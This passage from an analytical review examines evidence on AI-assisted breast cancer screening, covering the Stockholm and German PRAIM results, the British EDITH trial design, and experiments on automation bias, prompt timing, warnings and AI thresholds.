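| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

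Subtracting one row from another shows what each reader contributes. When the AI replaces the second radiologist, screening misses eight cancers that only the second radiologist flagged and finds 19 that only the AI flagged. It also avoids 160 recalls and adds 87. These changes account for the whole difference between the first two rows.

The study was designed to test whether one radiologist with AI finds at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists, and the AI combination easily met that standard. Dembrower and colleagues also call the combination superior, with a p-value of 0.017. That claim is less secure, because an exact test of 19 cancers against eight gives a p-value of about 0.05.

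"AI alone" still involves people, because a panel of two radiologists discussed all 3,162 examinations that the AI flagged. The panel also knew what the two original readers had thought, which it would not know if the AI were the only first reader. The same problem affects the pairing of one radiologist with AI, to a lesser degree, because the researchers left out the second radiologist's flags but the panel had already seen that radiologist's opinion.

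Dembrower and colleagues counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram. They could not calculate sensitivity because nobody yet knew which of the other women had cancer. Data on later interval cancers will help in estimating sensitivity, but cannot show which combination of readers best prevents interval cancers, because all three readers examined every woman's mammograms.

### Flags that only the AI raised

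The same subtraction shows how the panel treated flags from different readers:

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 |
| Second radiologist only | 1,030 | 160 (16%) | 8 |
| First radiologist, but not the AI | 1,810 | 695 (38%) | 15 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, where only one of the three readers flagged the woman. The panel was about three times as likely to recall her when that reader was the second radiologist as when it was the AI. But among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 5% of those flagged only by the second radiologist.

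Dembrower and colleagues think panel members were "nudged towards a negative decision" because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If so, the study underestimates how many cancers the AI could help to find. The high share of cancers among the recalled women fits this explanation, because a panel that demands more evidence before it accepts an AI flag will recall only the most suspicious cases. The high share could also mean that the panel was good at recognising which AI flags were right. The AI had marked the correct spot in all 19 cancers, which must have made the panel's job easier.

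The panel dismissed 1,811 examinations that only the AI had flagged, and the study doesn't show how many of those women had cancer. Two other prospective studies give a rough idea of what a more lenient panel would have found. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a study of 15,356 German women, the consensus meeting considered 861 examinations that only the AI had flagged. It recalled 149 of the women (17%), and ten had cancer. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, radiologists rechecked mammograms that the AI had flagged after ordinary double reading. They recalled 70 of those women (only about 3%), and 24 had cancer.

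Recall rates for AI-only flags ranged from about 3% to 17%, yet radiologists in all three studies found roughly one cancer for every 100 such flags. The German meeting recalled nearly four times as large a share of these women as the Stockholm panel but found hardly any more cancers per flag. This suggests that, by recalling fewer women, the Stockholm panel missed few cancers that further tests would have confirmed at the time. The comparison is loose because the studies used different software and thresholds, and cancer was more common among the German women.

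A woman whose AI flag was dismissed may also turn out to have cancer later. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examines this with the records of 50,000 women from two British centres, whose later diagnoses were already known. The researchers replaced the second reader's verdict with the AI's, and 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. After arbitration, one human reader plus AI was non-inferior to two human readers in sensitivity and specificity. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later had an interval cancer or a cancer found at the next screen.

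This simulation provides the clearest evidence that human arbitrators dismiss correct AI flags. But a wrong decision in it harmed nobody, and some of the cancers they dismissed may have been too faint to justify recalling the woman.

The extra cancers that AI finds matter less if they are mostly slow-growing. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, and four of those were of the aggressive triple-negative type. With so few cancers this may be chance, but a programme that replaced one radiologist with this software could find more slow-growing cancers and miss some aggressive ones that it now finds. The researchers estimate that one radiologist and the software would have found about 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists,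 a difference that was not statistically significant.

### An alert after the verdict in Germany

In ScreenTrustCAD, a panel member was the first person to see the AI's output. The German system shows the original reader some of the output before the verdict and the rest after. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the study's 119 radiologists independently read each mammogram, using their usual software or a viewer with AI from the company Vara. Some Vara staff co-wrote the paper.

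The AI viewer labelled 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, so radiologists saw that label before they opened the images. It labelled no other examinations in advance. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations clear, the viewer then showed an alert marking the suspicious spot, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. In that group of 260,739 women, the alerts led to the following decisions:

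| | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

The German radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts, whereas radiologists in the DMIST study of CAD left their rating unchanged in about 98% of cases. The German radiologists had better reason to pay attention, because they saw an alert in fewer than one in 100 examinations and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. With CAD, perhaps one mark in 400 to 800 was on a cancer.

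The consensus meeting then recalled half of the women whose alert a radiologist had accepted, ten times the share for AI-only flags in Stockholm. The German alerts were for more suspicious cases, since the Swedish system flagged nearly 6% of all examinations. But the German meeting also received each case with a colleague's support, which may make an AI finding easier to believe. The drawback is that one radiologist can reject an alert alone. German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of these women had cancer until they have been followed for two or three years.

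Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", which is too strong. Each woman had a second reader, who might have flagged some of these cancers without any alert. As in sequential studies of CAD, readers who expect a second chance may also be less careful the first time, so the 204 may include cancers they would have found had they not expected an alert.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

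To measure the AI's overall effect, the researchers compared the AI-supported examinations with 201,079 that both radiologists had read in other software. Each radiologist chose which software to use for each examination, often after seeing the label in the worklist, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations one after another in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer initially lacked a useful zoom function and its annotations were hard to display at consensus meetings.

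This habit put too many healthy women in the AI group and too many women with cancer in the control group. The researchers learned of it during the study and had to change their planned analysis. They now gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which two radiologists read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal. The adjustment changed the results considerably:

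| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and 2.5% fewer recalls (from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). Without adjustment, it had about 8% more cancers found and 16% more recalls. The claim that AI found more cancers without more false alarms therefore depends on the statistical adjustment.

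The model is reasonable because some pairs of radiologists recall many more women than others, and their habits could look like an effect of the AI if the comparison ignored them. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, and the method showed almost no effect when the researchers tested it on a made-up intervention that could have none. But no adjustment can account for what a radiologist noticed before switching software. If radiologists switched when a mammogram looked worrying, extra cancers would remain in the control group, and the study would underestimate the benefit of AI.

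The alerts are evidence that the gain in detection is real, since the 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. More than half of that gain was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the increase was not statistically significant. The benefit to women therefore depends heavily on how many of the additional DCIS cases would have become dangerous.

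### Cancers in examinations labelled normal

The "normal" label creates the same risk as a low score in MASAI, since the radiologist sees it before searching. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may, through automation bias, make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. They measured a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations labelled "normal" and 30 seconds for those with neither a label nor an alert. This difference doesn't show how much time the label saved, because they could not time the control group and normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway.

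The software computed the label for every woman, including those in the control group, which allows a more useful comparison:

| Examinations the AI labelled normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers, 16 more than they did. Such a shortfall would be expected if the label made them search less. A rough test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

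The table also contains evidence against disengagement. Radiologists sent just as many of these women to consensus meetings, although they should have sent fewer if the label had made them defer. The shortfall could also come from the way radiologists switched software. A radiologist might have opened an examination labelled normal, seen something suspicious and moved to the usual software to mark it up for the meeting. If the other reader did not use the AI viewer either, the cancer counted towards the control group. Some radiologists in the control group had therefore seen the label too, so the comparison did not separate those who knew it from those who did not.

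Even if the label caused the whole shortfall, 16 missed cancers would be few compared with the 204 that radiologists found after alerts. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody read the examinations labelled normal, the gain in cancer detection would fall only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would be 15% lower than in the control group. As in MASAI, readers could stop reading the least suspicious mammograms with little change in the overall detection rate. The calculation cannot include any cancers that both radiologists missed in these examinations, which follow-up will have to reveal.

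### Relaxing because the AI also reads

A radiologist who knows that a good AI system will check every mammogram might take less care, even without seeing its output, just as a first reader might when a colleague reads second. ScreenTrustCAD could not measure this effect because none of its radiologists read with the AI as the only other reader. They worked in ordinary double reading with a human colleague. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* has the same limitation.

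In Stockholm, one radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, and the AI's flags alone led to 246. If the radiologist had stopped looking and cleared everyone, the programme would apparently have lost at most 15 cancers and still found nearly as many as two radiologists.

This ignores the panel. At least one radiologist also flagged most of the 246 cancers the AI flagged, and the panel recalled 61% of women flagged by both the AI and a radiologist. If the remaining radiologist relaxes and overlooks a cancer that the AI flags, the panel is less likely to recall the woman, because the Stockholm panel recalled only 5% of women flagged by the AI alone. A panel that distrusts the AI's flags therefore makes a relaxed reader more dangerous. The panel would probably recognise many of the obvious cancers anyway, so the loss would be far smaller than those percentages suggest, but it could well exceed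 15.

An experiment on a set of mammograms with extra cancers tested the related case of a human who reads second, after the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives the second reader the final decision and compares the results after different first readers:

| First reader | First reader's sensitivity | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
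| A radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The second reader raised sensitivity by about six percentage points when paired with a human colleague, but by less than two when paired with the AI. Second readers may have deferred to the AI when it missed a cancer, or they may have dismissed some of its correct flags because its specificity was only 71.5% and it raised many false alarms. The overall figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and more accurate software might produce a different result.

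Researchers have not measured whether radiologists read less carefully in routine screening when AI replaces a colleague, though this is perhaps the most obvious risk. They have better evidence on panels. In the British simulation, arbitrators dismissed correct flags. Panels also accept wrong flags, but it is difficult to say how many of those decisions are mistakes, because most recalled women are healthy whether AI or a radiologist flags them. In Stockholm, the panel recalled 68 healthy women whom only the AI had flagged and 152 whom only the second radiologist had flagged.

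### The British EDITH trial

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will randomly assign women to screening with AI or with two human readers. Its leaders include Sian Taylor-Phillips, who studied reading order and fatigue in the CO-OPS trial, and Fiona Gilbert, who led the CADET II trial of CAD. The Department of Health and Social Care announced the trial in February 2025 in *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported at the time that it would start in April and use five AI systems.

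The British trial, EDITH, began recruiting on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that the first site is Cambridge University Hospitals and that the other sites, 30 in all, will open over the following months. Taylor-Phillips said her team had tested four AI systems for accuracy, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. The trial has no results yet.

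The official record, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women, although public announcements say nearly 700,000. The trial randomises whole clinic days, so everyone screened at a centre on a given day is in the same group. There are three equal groups:

| Group | Before the human verdict | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No AI | A second human reads |
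| AI as second reader | No AI | AI reads instead of a second human |
| AI triage | Readers can see the AI's risk assessment | One human reads low-risk cases, two read high-risk cases |

In all three groups, human arbitrators settle disagreements. In the triage group, the AI can also send the most suspicious examinations straight to arbitration, whatever the readers think. In MASAI, radiologists could clear women with the highest AI scores on their own judgment. In the triage group, arbitrators review such cases, though they may still dismiss them.

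The software's threshold will affect how many such cases arbitrators see. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial run of Google's system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without influencing women's care. The system had done well on old mammograms from British screening services, but the new ones differed enough that the researchers had to reset its threshold. If a system starts flagging too many healthy women, arbitrators may learn to distrust it, as radiologists did with CAD.

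For EDITH's two main outcomes, the researchers will test whether each AI group has a higher cancer detection rate than the standard group and whether it has at most two more recalls per 1,000 women. They consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 a worthwhile difference. They will report both outcomes before they have counted interval cancers. Enrolment should continue until November 2028, and the final analysis requires three years of follow-up or a second screen, so full results are unlikely before late 2031.

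With about 220,000 women in each group and an interval cancer rate like that in CO-OPS, each EDITH group should have about 430 interval cancers over three years, compared with 82 and 93 in MASAI's two groups. Ignoring clustering by clinic day, that would be enough to estimate the ratio of interval cancer rates between two groups to within about 13% either way. EDITH could then reliably detect a change of about a fifth in interval cancers, but probably not a change of 12%.

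The trial could also show whether readers relax when AI is the second reader. ISRCTN lists reader behaviour among the secondary outcomes, with factors such as batch length and reading time, but does not describe a specific test. A simple test would compare first readers in the standard group with those in the group where AI is the second reader. Both read without any AI output, and the only difference is whether a human or AI will check the result. If first readers paired with AI flag fewer cancers per 1,000 women, the most likely reason is that they are taking less care than they would with a human colleague. First readers should flag around 1,800 cancers in each group, which is enough to detect a drop of about a tenth.

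## Tested ways to keep the reader searching

The EDITH trial may show whether readers relax when AI is the only other reader, but it will not test ways to prevent that. Researchers have tried several methods in smaller experiments, by changing when readers see the prompts or what they know about the software's weaknesses. None of these experiments tested professional readers at the low rate of cancer found in screening.

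The obstacle is mostly practical, because at seven cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would have to go through about 14,000 mammograms to see 100 cancers. At 30 seconds each, that would take nearly 120 hours. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) instead used volunteers without medical training, who could get through 1,000 images in about two hours. One image in ten contained a cancer.

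That is still 14 times the screening rate, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar cites a 2005 experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work suggests this happens because people give up the search sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. These causes resemble the two forms of disengagement, although no software was involved.

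### Prompts after the reader's own search

Twenty volunteers learned to recognise cancers on a dozen practice images. The test images were real mammograms of healthy breasts. Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, had pasted a cancer into 100 of them, using only four different cancers. Simulated CAD drew a red box around 60 of these cancers. On another 20 images it boxed the wrong place, and on the last 20 it marked nothing. It also put a box on a quarter of the images without cancer.

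Each volunteer did the task twice. In one session, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, the volunteers answered first, then saw the image again with any boxes and answered a second time.

Participants missed 21% of the cancers when the CAD boxes appeared after their own search and 29% when the boxes were there from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly. The FDA requires American radiologists to search before seeing the CAD boxes, and Kunar recommends this order as the default for all clinics.

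However, the improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the software marked nothing, the order made no significant difference, and when the box was right, volunteers missed more cancers if they saw it late (11%, compared with 6%). Kunar suggests that people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. That would also fit the DMIST radiologists, who hardly ever changed their ratings after seeing CAD's marks.

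Whether a late display helps therefore depends on how often the software is right. If the overall figures count every cancer equally, the late display raised detection by about 28 percentage points for cancers without a correct box and lowered it by five points for the others. The two effects would cancel out with software that correctly marks about 85% of cancers, and with better software the late display would do harm. If the overall figures instead give equal weight to the three kinds of case, the break-even point is nearer 74%. The CAD in the British CADET II trial marked about 88% of cancers and the AI system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used flagged 69%, so real products fall on both sides of these break-even points. Radiologists won't gain and lose by the same amounts as the volunteers, but they could face the same trade-off.

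Volunteers may not have actually found some of the saved cancers. They had to say only whether there was a cancer, not where. Someone who had missed it and then saw a box elsewhere could switch to "cancer" because of the box, and the experiment would count that as a success. The second look averaged half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so volunteers hardly searched again. Kunar thinks they trusted the software to have found something they had missed. But that trust should also have produced more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and it didn't. She calls part of the pattern puzzling.

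Knowing that prompts will follow might also make the first search less thorough. Kunar describes a 2019 eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of the image before CAD appeared than they did without CAD. She argues that her own results count against this "safety net" effect, but they can't settle the question because she compared two ways of showing prompts and had no session without CAD. Late prompts could be better than early ones and still leave people searching less than they would without CAD.

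The volunteers also knew what shapes they were looking for, so their task was nearly all search, with little judgment. The experiment is therefore better evidence about readers who search too little than about readers who notice a cancer and then defer to the software. People dismiss correct prompts that arrive late, so Kunar suggests that arbitration might settle such cases. But in the German system, a single radiologist can reject a late alert.

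### Prompts on request

Readers can also search without prompts and ask for the software's opinion only when they want it. In a 2013 Dutch experiment that Kunar describes, Hupse and colleagues compared this with automatic prompts and found that readers detected masses better with opinions on request. The readers were radiologists, but cancer was far more common than in screening, and they saw some mammograms more than once.

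Drew and colleagues (2020), whose work Kunar also summarises, had people look for a letter T among Ls. When the software's marks appeared automatically, wrong marks did more harm if Ts were rare. In a separate experiment, having participants click on a spot to get a recommendation about it reduced the harm. They compared each method with unaided search but did not compare the two directly.

Kunar ran the direct comparison on another 20 volunteers, using the same kind of images, 10% of which showed cancer. After answering, the volunteers could ask to see the image again with any boxes.

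| | Boxes from the start | Boxes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

Readers asked for help on only 34% of the images. They asked on 35% of images without cancer and 40% of images with cancer, which was not a significant difference. Giving help only on request has a basic weakness, since a reader who has overlooked a cancer has no reason to ask about it. Readers are more likely to ask about a spot they have already noticed, and a low score from the computer may then lead them to dismiss it.

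When the volunteers did ask for the software's boxes, they missed about as many cancers as when the boxes appeared automatically, and wrong boxes led them to raise more false alarms. The option to ask seems to have reduced false alarms mainly because volunteers didn't use the software most of the time.

Boredom may explain some of that. About 14% of the answers came within a fifth of a second, which is too fast for any search, and Kunar discarded them. In the experiment with late prompts, she urged people to take their time and discarded only about 1% of answers. Radiologists with real patients should take more care, but Hupse and colleagues also reported that their readers made limited use of the option. Gommers and her colleagues are running an eye-tracking comparison that should give better evidence on how radiologists use it.

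### Warnings that the software can fail

Warnings take almost no effort to add. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested them on untrained volunteers, again with simulated CAD that correctly marked 60% of the cancers. In the first experiment, half of the 40 volunteers read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and the other half read that it was likely to make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. The two groups did equally well.

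The next two experiments used stronger messages. One group read that the prompts were often wrong and that they should ignore them. The other read that the prompts were accurate and that they should use them. The table shows how the warned group differed from the encouraged group:

| | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, prompt in the wrong place | Fewer | No significant difference |
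| Misses, no prompt | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Misses, correct prompt | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| False alarms, prompt on a healthy image | Fewer | Fewer |

When 10% of the images had a cancer, rather than 50%, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. The evidence that it reduced false alarms at 10% is stronger (p = 0.005) than the evidence that it reduced misses at 50%, which is weak (p = 0.04). The warning was also more accurate at 10%, where only 60 of the 305 prompts were on a cancer, compared with 60 of 105 at 50%.

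No group received a neutral message, so the difference might come from the encouragement as much as from the warning. People told that a tool is accurate and that they should use it may well follow it more than they otherwise would. The experiments also had no group that read without software, so they can't show whether a warning brings people back to the level of unaided reading.

There is little evidence that the warning made people search more. In the experiment where 50% of the images showed cancer, warned volunteers took an average of 1.6 seconds per image and encouraged volunteers took 1.7. The warned volunteers may have given less weight to the boxes. But they still missed fewer cancers when the box was right, so they did not manage to ignore the boxes. Kunar and Watson think that a bright box captures attention whether or not the viewer wants it to.

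The warning was also mainly about wrong prompts, but the danger in a clinic is often a missing prompt. Telling readers that the software misses about three cancers in ten would address that more directly. The old CAD label included such a warning, but these experiments did not test one. A programme could hardly use the strong version of the tested warning, because telling readers to ignore the software would defeat the purpose of buying it.

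The first experiment also offers some evidence about deferring. Its images contained both benign masses and cancers, and volunteers who reported a mass had to say which it was. They called more cancers benign when the software had marked a different place. Too little searching can't explain that mistake if they had already found the mass. Kunar and Watson report that only some of their laboratory's other experiments showed the same effect.

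Radiologists may respond differently. In the Dutch experiment with prompts on request, experienced readers relied less on the software than inexperienced ones, so Kunar and Watson expect trainees to benefit most from warnings. The Nottingham results suggest that experienced readers need help too.

### Displaying the AI's uncertainty

A suspicion score does not show how reliable it is. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues tested a display that sorts examinations into three zones. In the first, the AI's prediction of cancer is supposed to be reliable, and in the second, its prediction of no cancer is. For the remaining examinations, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. The team presented the results at the RSNA congress that ended on 3 December 2026, and Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*,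 reports these averages:

| | Unaided | Standard AI | Three-zone display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Share of cleared women who had no cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity did not differ significantly. Hall also gives the display's sensitivity as 93% in the article's summary, but 95% fits the other figures better. At 93%, specificity would have had to be more than 1.5 times as high with the display as without any AI, and a difference that large would probably have been significant.

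These results are striking, but the test was very unlike screening. A third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, compared with about one in 1,000 in the European Commission's example. The test may also have included only 60 readings of cancers under each condition, since the three sensitivities match 37, 44 and 57 out of 60. Bahl said that larger reader studies are needed. Hall's article does not say how experienced the readers were, and experience made a difference in Cologne.

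The uncertain zone should keep readers searching, but their searching there can't explain most of the gain. If readers fell back on their own judgment in that zone, they would find about 62% of its cancers. Even if they found every cancer in the other two zones, they could reach 95% overall only if the uncertain zone held no more than about 13% of the cancers. Most of the gain must have come from readers following confident predictions that were right, or from readers treating "uncertain" as a reason to recall the woman. Recalling women for that reason would be useful in a test, but in screening it could produce many false alarms.

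The display can also mislead readers when the AI is confidently wrong. If a faint cancer falls in the "no cancer" zone, the reader sees a low score marked as reliable. The important figures are therefore how many of the AI's missed cancers fall in the uncertain zone and how many of the others readers still find.

An ordinary score is easy to misread too. In the Swedish trial MASAI, only one in 14 women with a score of 10 out of 10 had cancer found at screening, but a reader might take that score to mean that cancer is nearly certain. A score of 35 out of 100 doesn't mean a 35% chance of cancer either, and that score may have reassured some of the Nottingham readers. Showing how many women with the same score turned out to have cancer might help, although each programme would have to work that out from its own records.

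Programmes could also use the AI's uncertainty to decide which examinations radiologists read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of more than 40,000 past examinations. Their strategy relied on the AI when it was confident and on radiologists when it was not. It would have reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection. Because radiologists would not see the examinations the AI was confident about, they could not defer to its predictions on those examinations or correct its mistakes. The study used past examinations, so it did not test how radiologists would read a list made up of uncertain cases.

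### Lowering the AI's threshold

The remedies so far try to change what readers do when the software misses a cancer. A programme can also reduce these misses by lowering the score at which the software flags an examination, but the software then flags more examinations. A press release from Hologic, which sells one such system, gives a rough idea of how many more. Bahl and colleagues ran the system on 7,500 past examinations, 600 of them with cancer, to see whether it could pick out those that radiologists should read first. The highest-scoring 11.6% of examinations contained 41.5% of the cancers, and the highest-scoring 20% contained 62.0%.

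Among 1,000 screened women, seven of them with cancer, moving from the first threshold to the second would flag one or two more cancers and about 73 more healthy women, or around 50 false flags for each extra cancer flagged. Readers would have found many of those cancers anyway. If a missed prompt lowers sensitivity by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham, and a flag undoes this loss, readers would detect about one in three of the extra flagged cancers because of the flag. That is roughly 150 false flags for each additional cancer detected. This ratio would be lower if the flags also helped readers find cancers that they would have missed unaided.

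The added reading time is a minor drawback of the extra flags. The Nottingham readers took nine seconds longer over mammograms with four or more prompts than over those with none. Even if each of the 73 extra flags took that long, the total would be 11 minutes, compared with more than eight hours to read 1,000 examinations at 30 seconds each. Prompts don't always slow readers down. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* reports that 20 readers worked faster with CAD, and the average in one group fell from 127 to 104 minutes per set of images. But they may have saved some of that time by searching less.

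False recalls are a more serious problem. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports a screening study in which readers assessed 315 women with cancer and 861 without, using CAD that drew prompts of different sizes. CAD placed at least one prompt on 64% of all cases. Readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms had prompts, whether or not they had cancer, and larger prompts on healthy women's mammograms were associated with more recalls. The prompts may not have caused all the extra recalls, because readers could have found the same harmless spots suspicious without CAD.

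The American experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closest to directly testing how the threshold affects readers. In it, less accurate marks made radiologists miss more cancers in unmarked areas. A lower threshold could therefore leave fewer cancers unmarked but make radiologists more likely to miss each one that remains. The newly marked cancers would also have the lowest scores on the screen, so they would be the easiest to dismiss.

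### Training and hidden test cases

Reviews often recommend remedies that nobody has tried in this setting. Conti and colleagues propose training, standardised reading procedures and AI that explains its outputs, but they don't report testing whether these reduce missed cancers. Kunar recommends teaching readers, especially newly qualified ones, about cognitive biases, and cites evidence that such training has improved other kinds of decisions. The trained readers in CADET II did well with CAD, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

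Auditing readers with known cases has more evidence behind it, at least as a way of measuring the problem. Kunar describes a 2013 study in which Evans and colleagues added a mammogram known to show a cancer to ordinary clinical work. Trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. A screening programme could do the same with cancers that its AI system fails to mark, showing some readers the AI's output and others only the images. This would measure the harm from missed prompts under normal working conditions, where readers expect almost every woman to be healthy.

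About 100 readings of hidden cancer cases with AI and 100 without would be enough to detect a drop in sensitivity of around 20 percentage points. Somewhat more would be needed if the same few cases were reused. Ten readers would each read 20 hidden cases. Over two years, that would add ten a year to the 35 to 45 real cancers that someone reading 5,000 examinations a year already sees. Adding many more might make cancer common enough to change how people read. The programme would also have to remove the hidden cases before they reached arbitration or produced a letter.

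Hidden test cases could help keep readers searching if readers learned straight away whether they had missed a cancer, which never happens in ordinary screening. This feedback would show them the kinds of cancer their software misses. Researchers would still have to test whether readers then search unmarked tissue more carefully or only recall more women.
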